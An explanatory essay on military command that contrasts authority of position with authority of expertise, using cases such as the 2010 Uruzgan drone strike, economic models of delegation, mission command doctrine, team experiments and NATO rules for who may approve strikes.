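# Authority of Position and Authority of Expertise in Military Command

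## Position, expertise and the levels of command

Command is the lawful authority of one person over members of an armed force, and armed forces attach it to posts. A battalion commander may give orders to the battalion until a successor takes over the post, when that right passes to the successor. Much of the knowledge needed for a decision on the use of force is held by other people, such as intelligence analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists, experienced sergeants and the crew watching a target on a screen. Two kinds of authority therefore operate side by side. *Position authority* is the right to decide and give orders that comes with a post in the chain of command. *Expertise authority* is the influence a person has because others believe that he or she knows the matter better, and it affects whose account of the facts the decision-maker accepts.

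Different people held the authority of position and the authority of expertise in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. US Special Forces and Afghan troops were fighting insurgents near the village of Khod when an American Predator drone began watching three vehicles. The Special Forces ground commander had the right to order an attack, but he depended on the drone's crew, at an Air Force base in Nevada, for information about the vehicles. Image analysts, or "screeners", at another base helped the crew, and an air controller relayed the crew's reports to the commander.

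*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that quotes the investigation file, follows one message down this line. At 0538 the screeners typed that two children were at one of the vehicles, a red SUV. A member of the drone crew read the message aloud and added that he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the air controller about "two possible children in the SUV". He later explained to the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, that the crew called something a "possible" when a screener reported it but they were unsure themselves. This seemingly prudent habit replaced the screeners' level of confidence with the crew's, and the commander had no way of telling.

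According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the drone crew led the ground force commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents, and intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack his force. Helicopters fired on the convoy. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, according to the official summary of McHale's findings on DVIDS, the US military's media service. McHale also faulted the command posts above the commander. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes him as saying that they "failed to provide the ground force commander with the evidence and analysis" that the vehicles posed no threat. The commander kept the authority to decide, but he relied on information that other people had assembled.

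### Two kinds of authority

The German sociologist Max Weber gives the classic account of position authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Under what he calls legal authority, people obey an impersonal body of rules. They obey a superior only because the rules have placed that person in an office, and only within the office's "sphere of competence". Weber treats the modern army as a bureaucracy in this sense and the officer as its official. He also excludes mere influence from his definition of authority, so someone who gets his way through skill in discussion does not have authority on that ground alone.

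The limits of the sphere mattered in October 2015, when an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. General John Campbell, who announced the results of the US inquiry, said that the American commander in Kunduz "lacked the authority to direct the aircrew to engage the facility". The commander was also out of visual range and could not adequately distinguish the hospital from the intended target (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack 'shocking,' medical group says*, 2015). On Campbell's account, the aircrew fired even though the commander had neither the authority nor the knowledge to direct the attack, whereas the Uruzgan commander lacked only the knowledge.

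In Weber's pure type of bureaucracy, officials are appointed for their technical qualifications, often tested by examination, and he describes bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Some of that knowledge comes from training, and some from service itself, which gives officials facts and files that outsiders lack. Knowledge supports the hierarchy at most levels but weakens it at the top. Ministers and presidents need no technical qualification for their offices, and Weber argues that in the long run the trained permanent official is more likely to get his way than the minister above him.

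Talcott Parsons (1947), in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, objected that Weber had conflated the authority of office with the authority of expertise. In his first example, a corporation's treasurer may sign cheques for enormous sums, but nobody supposes that he is better at signing cheques than the bank clerk who cashes them. His "competence" is purely a legal power. In his second, a physician in private practice gives "orders" that patients mostly follow, although he holds no office over them and cannot compel them. They comply because they believe he has knowledge that they lack and cannot check in detail. Parsons added that professionals working inside large organisations, such as hospitals and universities, tend to form a "company of equals" rather than a hierarchy.

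Parsons conceded that people in high office are usually more able in some respects than those below them. But he argued that superior knowledge is not part of what defines an office, and that an executive's ability may be of a different kind from an engineer's. The distinction is less clear in armies than in his examples because military lawyers, doctors and analysts also hold rank, so a major who advises a colonel is both an expert and a subordinate. Still, it fits Uruzgan well. The screeners had no power over the commander, so their report could affect him only if he believed it. Parsons's patient can at least meet the doctor and see his licence, whereas the commander received the screeners' judgement at third hand, without being told how confident they were.

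Social psychology draws a similar distinction from the follower's point of view. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), John French and Bertram Raven listed five sources of power: reward, coercion, legitimacy, identification with the other person (referent power) and expertise. Legitimate power rests on the follower's belief that the other person has a right to direct him and that he has a duty to accept that direction. Expert power rests on the follower's belief that the other person has special knowledge in a field, and it is normally limited to that field. A specialist whom nobody believes therefore has no expert power, even if he is right, and someone who is wrong can have it if others believe him.

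### What a commander can hand down

US doctrine bases command on position. The Army's 2019 command manual, ADP 6-0, defines command and control as the authority and direction that "a properly designated commander" exercises over the forces placed under him, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. Under this definition, a commander must be designated but need not know more than his subordinates. NDU Press (2017), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, describes the chain of command as a web of appointed commanders running from the President down to the lowest private, seaman or airman.

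This section distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. Authority is the right to decide and to give orders. Responsibility means being the person to whom an act and its results are properly attributed, morally or legally. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) likewise gives each its own heading in its chapter on the nature of command.

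Gentzler and Turner state without qualification in *Commandership*, an essay on US Army doctrine, that a commander can delegate authority to subordinates but not responsibility or accountability, which stay with the post. Their example is the note General Eisenhower wrote on the eve of the Normandy landings in case they failed. He had given enormous powers to the commanders of the troops, ships and aircraft, but he wrote that any blame "is mine alone". Drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, they argue that accountability should stay with the person who decides because people who know in advance that they will have to explain themselves think more systematically and self-critically.

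Under this rule, a commander who lets somebody else decide must still answer for the outcome, but subordinates can also be responsible. McHale blamed the Predator crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and faulted the command posts as well, though neither had the right to order the attack. Large-scale delegation depends on commanders remaining answerable for what they delegate, including under *mission command*, the doctrine in which a superior sets the purpose and limits and the subordinate chooses the method.

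### Levels, staffs and sergeants

Each link in the chain of command is a *level of command*, a layer of the force with its own commander. The figures below are rounded and follow the US Army, and other armies differ. The time horizons, or how far ahead each level usually plans, are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Level | Approximate size | Who commands or leads | Staff | Usual time horizon |
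|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or theatre headquarters | The whole force, or all forces in a campaign | A senior general or admiral, under political leaders | Many hundreds, sometimes thousands | Months to years |
| Corps | 20,000–45,000 | Lieutenant general | Several hundred | Days to weeks |
| Division | 10,000–16,000 | Major general | Several hundred | Several days |
| Brigade | 3,000–5,000 | Colonel (in some armies a brigadier) | Around a hundred | One to three days |
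| Battalion | 400–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel | A few dozen | Up to about a day |
| Company | 100–200 | Captain (in some armies a major) | None; a deputy and a senior sergeant help | Hours |
| Platoon | 20–45 | Lieutenant | None; a platoon sergeant helps | Minutes to hours |
| Squad | 8–12 | Sergeant | None | Minutes |

As the staff column shows, specialists cluster at the upper levels, where there is room for them and time to use them, and this explains much of the difficulty. In the US Army the lowest level with its own legal adviser is normally the brigade. A company commander who wants a lawyer or an imagery analyst has to reach one by radio. The Special Forces detachment in Uruzgan, a type of unit that normally has about twelve soldiers, had no specialists of this kind, so the failure of the command posts above it mattered a great deal.

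In armies, the *line* commands units and the *staff* helps commanders make decisions. A line commander gives orders in his own right. A staff officer collects information, works out options, drafts orders and checks that units carry them out, but issues those orders in the commander's name. A division's head of intelligence may outrank every battalion commander's adviser, but he has no authority of his own to move a battalion. Staff officers thus resemble Weber's permanent official, who has great influence over decisions but no right to sign them.

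Doctrine also determines which specialists must be consulted. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) records a reservation in which the United States declines to have a gender adviser review targets before validation. US procedure requires a review by intelligence, operations and legal staff. A compulsory review ensures that specialists are consulted, but it does not determine how much weight the commander gives their advice.

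Every unit also has a division between officers and *non-commissioned officers* (NCOs). Officers hold a commission from the state and usually enter through an academy, a university programme or an officer school. NCOs, the corporals and sergeants, rise from the enlisted ranks by experience. To an outsider, this division looks oddest in the platoon, where a lieutenant in his or her first post leads the unit and outranks the platoon sergeant, who may have served ten years longer. The lieutenant has position authority, but the sergeant has expertise authority on most practical matters, so a sensible lieutenant listens to the sergeant. NCOs also hold position authority, since a sergeant leads each squad and gives it orders. In the US Army, though, formal command, which carries legal and disciplinary powers, normally starts with the company commander, and the sergeant leads the squad under that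 officer's authority.

### Targeting, its law and its software

*Targeting* is the process of selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each, so that individual attacks serve the commander's aims. *Deliberate targeting* deals with targets that planners know about beforehand. NATO staffs list candidates, develop intelligence on them, validate them and move them to a joint target list or a restricted one. *Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that planners identified too late for that cycle or did not select in time, and it compresses the same steps into hours or minutes. NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for fights too immediate for either process, and its targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence. Both kinds of targeting require someone to hold *target engagement authority*, the authority to approve an attack on a given kind of target.

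More time does not guarantee better knowledge. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). US databases had listed the site as a military facility for years, so there had been time to check it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. These details call for some caution because they come from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. If they are right, the analyst's observation never reached the people choosing targets in the seven years before the strike.

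Three rules of the law of armed conflict bind anyone who plans or approves an attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of *precautions* requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of all three as binding.

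The rules assess a decision from the position of the person who made it. NATO expects commanders to classify a doubtful object "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". What a screener knew therefore affects the lawfulness of a commander's choice mainly if it reached the commander, or would have reached him had he taken feasible steps to check. States have disagreed about how to treat the doubt that remains. NATO's text presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation in 2021 because it thought such a presumption could demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense moved much closer to the NATO position when it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise.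 A word like "possible" matters much more when such a presumption applies.

Software is now used in these decisions in two ways. A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on, such as whether to attack a particular building or vehicle. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A person decides to activate it in a certain area, for a certain time and against a certain type of target, and its sensors and software then determine which particular object it strikes. The same image-recognition program could be used in either system, so the difference lies in what the person decides.

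The Maven Smart System is a decision-support platform from Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. US forces used it heavily in the Iran campaign, but people kept position authority throughout. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to officials familiar with the Minab inquiry, some staff at US Central Command appeared to expect Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". If the officials are right, those staff deferred to Maven as they would to an expert, on a matter where Palantir claimed no expertise for it.

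## Choosing the level at which a decision is made

At Uruzgan, and apparently at Minab, someone in the force had the knowledge needed for the decision, but it never reached the people deciding. A force can deal with this by moving the knowledge to whoever holds the decision, or the decision to whoever holds the knowledge. But reports take time and lose detail on the way up, and a decision handed down may go to someone who knows one street well and nothing beyond it. The right level therefore depends on the kind of decision, and a force will sensibly keep some decisions at national headquarters and leave others to a squad.

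### What pushes a decision up or down

Knowledge can be a reason to make a decision at a higher or a lower level. A patrol leader can see whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade, but a division headquarters may know that the building behind him is a clinic. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, an essay in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hill and Niemi (2017) distinguish situational awareness, which is knowledge of the current facts, from situational understanding, which is the ability to explain those facts and say what to do about them. Cameras and data links now carry much of the awareness upwards. Understanding is scarcer, and it may lie with a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle. Hill and Niemi's example is Apollo 13, whose astronauts knew their situation well but needed engineers on the ground to work out how to adapt an air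 filter. Technically new problems tend to move up to specialists, while problems with too much local detail to fit into a message tend to move down.

Urgency tends to move decisions to lower levels. A report that takes ten minutes to pass up three levels of command is no use in deciding what to do about a car that will be gone in five. But a force can sometimes slow the situation instead of hurrying the decision. Hill and Niemi point out that special operations teams have learned to control the tempo of raids where they can isolate the target. Before delegating a decision for the sake of speed, a commander can therefore ask whether waiting would lose anything.

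The harm an error could do is usually a reason to make the decision at a higher level. A commander can reverse a mistaken order to move a platoon but not a mistaken air strike. Higher levels have the lawyers and analysts who might catch the mistake, and forces often set a threshold of expected civilian casualties above which a higher level must approve a strike. An extra level of approval adds care only if the people there have time and information of their own. Otherwise it adds a signature and a delay, and the delay can get people killed when a unit is under fire.

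A decision about scarce resources moves up to the lowest level that commands everyone who wants them. If a brigade has one surveillance drone and three battalions ask for it, no battalion commander can weigh the other two requests. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same pattern in companies, where headquarters keeps decisions that affect the whole firm, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, and divisions do their own purchasing. The number of operations also matters, because a headquarters can follow a handful closely but not a hundred.

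Decisions with high political stakes move up the chain of command, occasionally as far as the head of government. Hill and Niemi give the example of the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, when a captain's mistake might have started a nuclear war. They add that social media seems to be making small tactical decisions more consequential. This is hard to turn into a rule because the political importance of a decision often becomes clear only afterwards.

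If communications are likely to fail, the decision has to be delegated to a lower level beforehand, because a unit that has lost contact cannot ask for authority. Partial failure is harder to notice. Hill and Niemi describe communications by their fidelity (whether the message arrives as the sender meant it), granularity (how much relevant detail it carries) and timeliness. At Uruzgan, fidelity failed when the drone crew downgraded the screeners' report to a "possible".

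These considerations regularly conflict. If a suspected commander is about to drive through a crowded market, the urgency of an attack is a reason to decide at a low level, but the danger to civilians is a reason to decide at a high one. No formula settles such a case, but economists have analyzed parts of the problem precisely enough to correct some intuitions.

### Keeping the decision, delegating it or asking for a report

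Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which corresponds to position authority in an army, from *real authority*, the effective control over a decision. In their model, a superior (she) and a subordinate (he) each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e, and each can raise the chance of success by working harder at it. If she finds out, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If she does not and he does, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. His favourite is worth only αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her effort, a superior who keeps the decision can expect

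EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she delegates, an informed subordinate takes his own favourite, and she gets hers only when she knows the facts and he does not:

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

The difference between the two is Ee(1 − α)B. If effort is held fixed, who holds the right to decide therefore matters only when both people know the facts and want different things. When the superior holds that right but does not know the facts, her subordinate has the real authority.

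That difference is never negative, so on this count alone she should keep every decision. Delegation can still leave her better off, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find out the facts, although his superior has less. In an invented example with B = 1 and α = 0.8, suppose that E is 0.5 and e is 0.4 when she keeps the decision, which gives her 0.66. If delegation raises e to 0.9 and lowers E to 0.3, she gets 0.75.

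In an army, this argument seems more plausible for slower work, such as preparing options or checking an old target file, where people who expect their superiors to overrule them may stop making an effort. A sergeant whose squad is in danger does not need the prospect of authority to make him look for the enemy. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate may withhold what he knows if his interests differ enough from his superior's, because the information would help her overrule him.

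Their account of how real authority passes to subordinates applies more directly. This happens when a superior has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time before a deadline, even though her formal powers stay the same. Requiring a busy general's approval therefore does not necessarily mean that the general makes the judgement. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US special operations forces in Iraq, describes something close to this in his book *Team of Teams* (2015). His staff would wake him at night to approve air strikes, and he came to doubt that he was adding much, because he usually knew only what the officers in front of him had just told him. He eventually let subordinates make many of those decisions.

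In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), the economist Wouter Dessein considers a narrower case, in which the subordinate already knows the facts and the superior must either hand over the decision or ask for a report and decide herself. In the standard example, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose it represents how much force a situation calls for. The superior's loss is the square of the gap between the action and the state. The subordinate's loss has the same form, except that he always wants b more than the state calls for, perhaps because his own soldiers are in danger. Both know his bias, b.

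If the superior decides without asking, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the subordinate chooses the state plus b, and the superior loses b².

Asking for a report is more complicated, because she cannot take an exact figure at face value. If she did, the subordinate would add b to it, and if she then subtracted b, he would add more, so exact reports would be unreliable. Only a vague report can be honest. At b = 0.1, the best one has two possible messages, "low" for states under 0.3 and "high" for states above it, and she responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At a state of exactly 0.3, the subordinate would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he has no reason to lie when the state is above or below 0.3. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.01 if she had delegated.

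Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, MIT lecture notes on such messages, explains that in general they can carry information only if the sender's and receiver's interests are at least partly aligned. In this example, even the two-message report conveys no information once b reaches 0.25. The table gives the superior's average loss for several levels of bias.

| Subordinate's bias, b | Decide without asking | Best credible report | Delegate fully | Delegate up to a cap of 1 − b |
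|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 (no credible report) | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Whenever the superior could learn anything from a subordinate's report, delegating the decision is better than asking for the report. Full delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 0.29. At 0.3, the loss from delegating is 0.09, which is greater than the loss from deciding without the subordinate's information, so a superior who must choose between keeping the whole decision and delegating all of it should keep it.

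She can do better than either by delegating within a limit, as the last column shows, because even a badly biased subordinate may know enough to be worth trusting with part of a decision. If b = 0.3 and she lets him choose anything up to 0.7, her average loss falls to 0.054. He still overshoots when the situation calls for little force, but the limit stops him where he would want the most.

Dessein's comparison is harder to apply when there are people between the person who decides and the person who knows the facts. Pinghan Liang models a minister, a senior official and a junior one. Only the junior knows the facts, everything he reports passes through the senior, and the minister cannot delegate the decision directly to him. Liang argues that delegation can then lose its advantage over reporting. Armies resemble this model more than Dessein's two-person model, since a brigade commander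 normally delegates to battalion commanders, who may know little more than he does about a particular house.

Several of the model's assumptions also fail in war. The subordinate in the model knows the state perfectly, whereas a real one may be tired or deceived by the enemy. The model's reports are free, instantaneous and impossible to check, whereas a real headquarters may have its own drone over the same street. If the superior's own sources give her an average squared error below 0.01, she should keep the decision even when b is only 0.1. The squared loss treats too much force and too little as equally bad, and it includes harm to civilians only if the superior's preferences do. The model also leaves out neighbouring units, shared aircraft and laws that reserve a decision to a particular office. It still gives a useful reason to doubt the usual compromise of keeping the decision and asking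 for more reports, because a report from someone with a stake in the answer may be worth much less than it appears.

### Mission command and command by negation

Mission command is the main military doctrine of delegation. It is usually traced to Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", which grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 and developed further under Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857. Hill and Niemi attribute *Auftragstaktik* largely to the communications of the time, which made it unrealistic to send explicit orders throughout a battle.

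Historians doubt that the Prussian and German armies practised Auftragstaktik, or mission command, as consistently as later admirers suppose. The word seems to date from a quarrel over tactical regulations in the 1890s, and opponents possibly used it as a label. Robert Citino, an American historian of the German army, argues that German officers seldom used it and spoke instead of the independence of subordinate commanders. He also describes how Hitler's orders to stand fast, and radios that let high headquarters interfere, reduced that independence during the Second World War. Superiors did not always welcome independent action. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked a strong French position on his own initiative and upset Moltke's plan. Neighbouring commanders, also acting on their own initiative, marched towards the sound of the guns and rescued him.

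In the fuller versions of the doctrine, a subordinate with a mission-type order may choose his method and may even abandon the task if events have made it pointless and another action would serve the purpose better. The superior still sets the purpose, allocates troops and support, draws the boundaries between units, limits the use of force and has the right to step in. For example, a company commander ordered to secure a bridge so that a relief convoy can cross by noon may choose his route and timing, but he may not approve an air strike on a house beside the bridge if his superiors hold that authority at brigade level.

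Command by negation is a variant in which the subordinate announces what he intends to do and goes ahead unless his superior objects. The US Navy has long used it to defend groups of ships. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) contrasts it with command by permission, in which the subordinate must wait for an answer. The two differ most when the superior is too busy to reply, since only command by negation then lets the subordinate proceed.

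Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement in companies, which they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts a project without approval. Stopping it later causes some loss, so the superior does so only when letting it continue would cause a larger one. This preserves more of the subordinate's initiative than requiring prior approval, and more of the superior's control than full delegation. In Dessein's model, however, keeping a veto typically leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The two models address different problems, since Aghion and Tirole's subordinate still has to be motivated to find out the facts, while Dessein's already knows them and can shape his proposal to get past the veto.

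Under command by negation, a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. When the action is a use of force, the objection must arrive in time to stop it. A superior can recall a patrol an hour after it leaves, but not a missile in its last seconds of flight. Silence is also ambiguous, because the superior may agree or may not have read the message. Command by negation therefore suits actions that unfold slowly or that a commander can undo, and it is a poor way to authorise an attack near civilians.

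### The case for "flexive command"

Hill and Niemi object to making delegation the starting point. They argue that American doctrine had come to treat mission command as the way to command rather than one option, so officers asked how to delegate before asking whether to. They propose "flexive command", in which the decision goes to the person with the best understanding who can still act in time, whether that person is above or below the current decision-maker. Officers would consider how fast and controllable the decision cycle is, how complex the problems are, how burdensome communication is and what political consequences failure would have.

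In the essay, Hill and Niemi dispute both of the usual arguments for mission command. The first is that decentralised armies have historically won. Hill and Niemi reply that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, the tight infantry formations of two great empires, could not have worked if the men inside them had made independent decisions. The second is that war is fast and confusing, so only the people on the spot can know enough. Hill and Niemi answer that sensors are reducing this advantage, and that speed is worth little if the choice is bad. They also think that good judgement is rare at every level, and that giving more freedom to officers of uneven ability will produce uneven results. That unevenness can be useful when nobody yet knows the solution. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier thought of fitting tanks with steel prongs to break through hedgerows, his local commander let him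 try it, and it soon became standard.

Defenders of mission command can reply that the doctrine never required constant delegation. The 1996 Marine Corps manual, which Hill and Niemi themselves quote, states that no commander will rely purely on either detailed or mission methods. The US Army's 2019 command manual, published two years after their essay, describes mission command as decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation" and discusses when commanders should tighten control. Defenders can also argue that if superiors take over whenever the video link is good, junior officers get no practice at making decisions and will be unprepared when the link fails.

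Uruzgan partly supports both sides. The screeners knew more despite being far from the fighting, much as Hill and Niemi would expect. But the command posts above the ground commander failed him by not using what the force knew.

Flexive command also has a practical gap, because somebody has to decide who understands the situation best. In an army that person will normally be a superior, who may overrate her own understanding because she has the larger screen. If a staff officer is the best judge, he has no authority of his own to command the unit. Hill and Niemi admit that their idea is at an early stage and offers few simple prescriptions. Its most useful contribution is probably the point that neither "delegate if possible" nor "refer it up if in doubt" is a safe default for every decision.

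### Experiments on command structures

Few experiments have varied the structure of a military team while keeping its task the same, and those few are small. Jin and Levis (1990), in *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, used a simplified simulation of naval air defence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They formed 15 teams, each with two people and a computer as the third member. Of the 30 people, 28 were students. In the parallel structure, three equals each defended a sector and exchanged information about aircraft in the areas where their sectors overlapped. In the hierarchical structure, two subordinates divided the space between them, reported any aircraft in the overlap to a supervisor and waited for a command. The experimenters then shortened the time available.

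Accuracy collapsed slightly earlier in the hierarchical teams, when the available time fell to an average of 62.5 seconds, against 58.6 seconds in the parallel teams. Jin and Levis had predicted this because the hierarchy gave subordinates the heaviest minimum workload. But this is weak evidence that hierarchies fail sooner, since the gap is only about four seconds, the standard deviations are 10.1 and 17.3 seconds, and Jin and Levis report no test of statistical significance. They also found that, at most time limits, accuracy varied less from team to team under the hierarchy. Closer coupling between members seems to have hidden individual differences, which fits Hill and Niemi's point that freedom produces uneven results.

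Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California tested 54 military officers in a richer simulation, in which a joint force landed on beaches and captured an airport and a port (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999, *Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control*). They compared three command structures. The first, called "autonomous", gave each of six commanders most of the resources he needed for his own tasks. The second, called "interdependent", divided resources by function, so the six commanders had to borrow from one another. The third was also autonomous but had only four commanders for the same work.

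On the planned tasks, the six-commander autonomous teams scored 91.3 per cent for accuracy, the interdependent teams 84.0 and the four-commander teams 79.9. The overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), even though Hocevar and colleagues had added results from the final training runs to enlarge the sample. The difference in defence was clearer. Enemy forces got through to attack 11.3 times on average with four commanders and about six times in either structure with six (p = 0.006). The four-commander teams had kept up reasonably well on their main tasks while their defence suffered. The most likely explanation is that four people had too much to do, although the design cannot separate the effect of workload from that of practice in coordination.

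In an earlier experiment in the series, all nine teams of officers chose the interdependent structure over alternatives that computer modelling had rated more efficient. Some officers argued that having to coordinate would keep everyone focused on the whole mission and help them deal with surprises. Hocevar (2000), in *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures*, tested that idea with 36 officers in six teams, each of which used both structures. She added unrehearsed events that required several commanders to act together, such as a fishing trawler laying mines in a shipping lane.

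The averages matched what the officers would have predicted. Autonomous teams were more accurate on the planned tasks (96.7 per cent to 92.6), and interdependent teams were more accurate on the surprises (90.8 per cent to 86.0). With only six teams, neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had clearer effects than structure. The average time for defensive tasks that needed several commanders fell from 479 seconds in the first run to 279 in the second, whichever structure came first.

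These findings don't show how high in the hierarchy a decision should be made. Hocevar told all her teams that the commander had already delegated authority, so she varied how much units depended on one another, not the degree of centralisation. Her results mainly concern whether units should share scarce resources. Giving each unit its own resources seems to help with work that planners can foresee. Sharing them may help with work that planners cannot foresee, if that finding holds up in a larger sample.

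### How overload at one level spreads to others

Assigning a decision to one level of command also affects every other decision made at that level. Hubbard and colleagues model a headquarters that receives orders from above and requests from the field, and sends out commands. As its load rises, its share of wrong commands stays low at first and then climbs steeply. Each wrong command causes confusion below, which produces K new requests for a decision. A high K represents a field force that cannot correct its superiors' mistakes by itself.

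Suppose that ten orders arrive every hour, a tenth of the commands are wrong, and each wrong command generates two further requests (K = 2). Each command then generates 0.2 of a further request on average, and the load settles at 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5 an hour. If rising load pushes the share of wrong commands to half, each command generates one further request on average, and the backlog grows without end. Since errors increase with load, a headquarters can pass from a stable load to a growing backlog without much warning.

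Hubbard and colleagues then link several such units into a hierarchy. Performance again stays nearly level as orders increase, and then collapses. One overloaded subordinate sends the superior so many requests that the superior starts to make mistakes, and those mistakes affect other subordinates who had been coping well. A brigade that insists on approving every small action in one battalion's area may therefore make worse decisions about another battalion's strikes.

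Hubbard and colleagues suggest remedies including mission-type orders, command by negation, less coordination and a willingness to ignore low-priority requests. The simulated organisation could also handle more work before it failed when an intermediary shifted work away from struggling units. These results come from simulation alone, and the researchers present the model as a guide to general tendencies. They concede that good evidence for the underlying trade-off between speed and accuracy is scarce for teams, as opposed to individuals doing simple tasks. The advice to reduce coordination is also in some tension with Hocevar's tentative suggestion that practice in coordinating helps when something unexpected happens.

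The model measures an error only by the extra work it sends back to headquarters, so it leaves out harm to anyone outside the organisation. A force that stayed stable by ignoring minor queries would do well in the simulation even if one of those queries was a screener's doubt about who was in a vehicle.

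## Writing down who may approve a strike

Before an operation starts, armed forces write down which posts may approve each kind of attack and the limits on each post's authority, so that an officer who receives a request for a strike already knows whether the decision is hers. The result often resembles the capped delegation in Dessein's model, where a subordinate chooses freely up to a limit. Real limits are harder to enforce than the model's, because many depend on someone's estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

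### Directives, rules and lists

The targeting annex to the operation plan is the central document in a NATO operation. NATO expects planners to use it to record who holds target engagement authority, which groups of targets forces may attack, how certain the identification must be, how analysts should estimate civilian harm and what casualty estimate requires a report to a higher level. British forces use a Targeting and Effects Directive to define targets and say who can take which decisions, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank.

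*Rules of engagement* are orders about when forces may use force and by what means. The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit. Governments often set tighter limits for political reasons, but NATO commanders may never set looser ones. A pilot who sees a lawful target may therefore still lack permission to attack it.

Two kinds of list deal with particular places. A *no-strike list* records things that forces must not attack because law or policy protects them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US targeting doctrine of 2018, gives hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war as examples. A *restricted target list* contains valid military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as consulting a particular agency first or avoiding cluster munitions. A mobile phone mast might be on the list because friendly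 troops use it too. Anyone who wants to go beyond a restriction must ask the headquarters that imposed it.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US commander for each region approves the no-strike list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. Intelligence agencies report protected sites for entry in a national database. The list protects a school only if someone has recorded it as a school, and US databases reportedly still listed the site at Minab as a military facility.

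### Assigning authority by target, harm and urgency

NATO delegates target engagement authority down the chain of command in portions. The North Atlantic Council, on which NATO's member governments sit, authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. NATO's supreme commander in Europe may keep part of that authority and passes the rest to the commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation. If the rules allow, the task-force commander can delegate smaller portions to the component commanders, who control the air, land, sea and special operations forces.

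A target that exceeds a commander's portion goes back up the chain of command. The supreme commander's headquarters also reviews requests to attack restricted targets, to take something off the no-strike list or to attack a type of target the Council never approved. The supreme commander can then approve the attack, reject it or refer it to the Council. Under US doctrine, a case similarly goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria for a theatre of war.

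NATO publishes a sample table for *time-sensitive targets*, which forces must usually strike immediately or lose the chance to attack. The entries below come from that sample, not from a real operation. The damage levels run from 1 to 5, and level 5 requires the closest scrutiny.

| Sample target | Who may approve | Highest permitted damage level |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous anti-aircraft missile system | Component commander | 4 |
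| Loaded ballistic missile launcher | Task-force commander | 5 |
| Political leader | Supreme commander | 5 |
| Military leader | Component commander | 4 |

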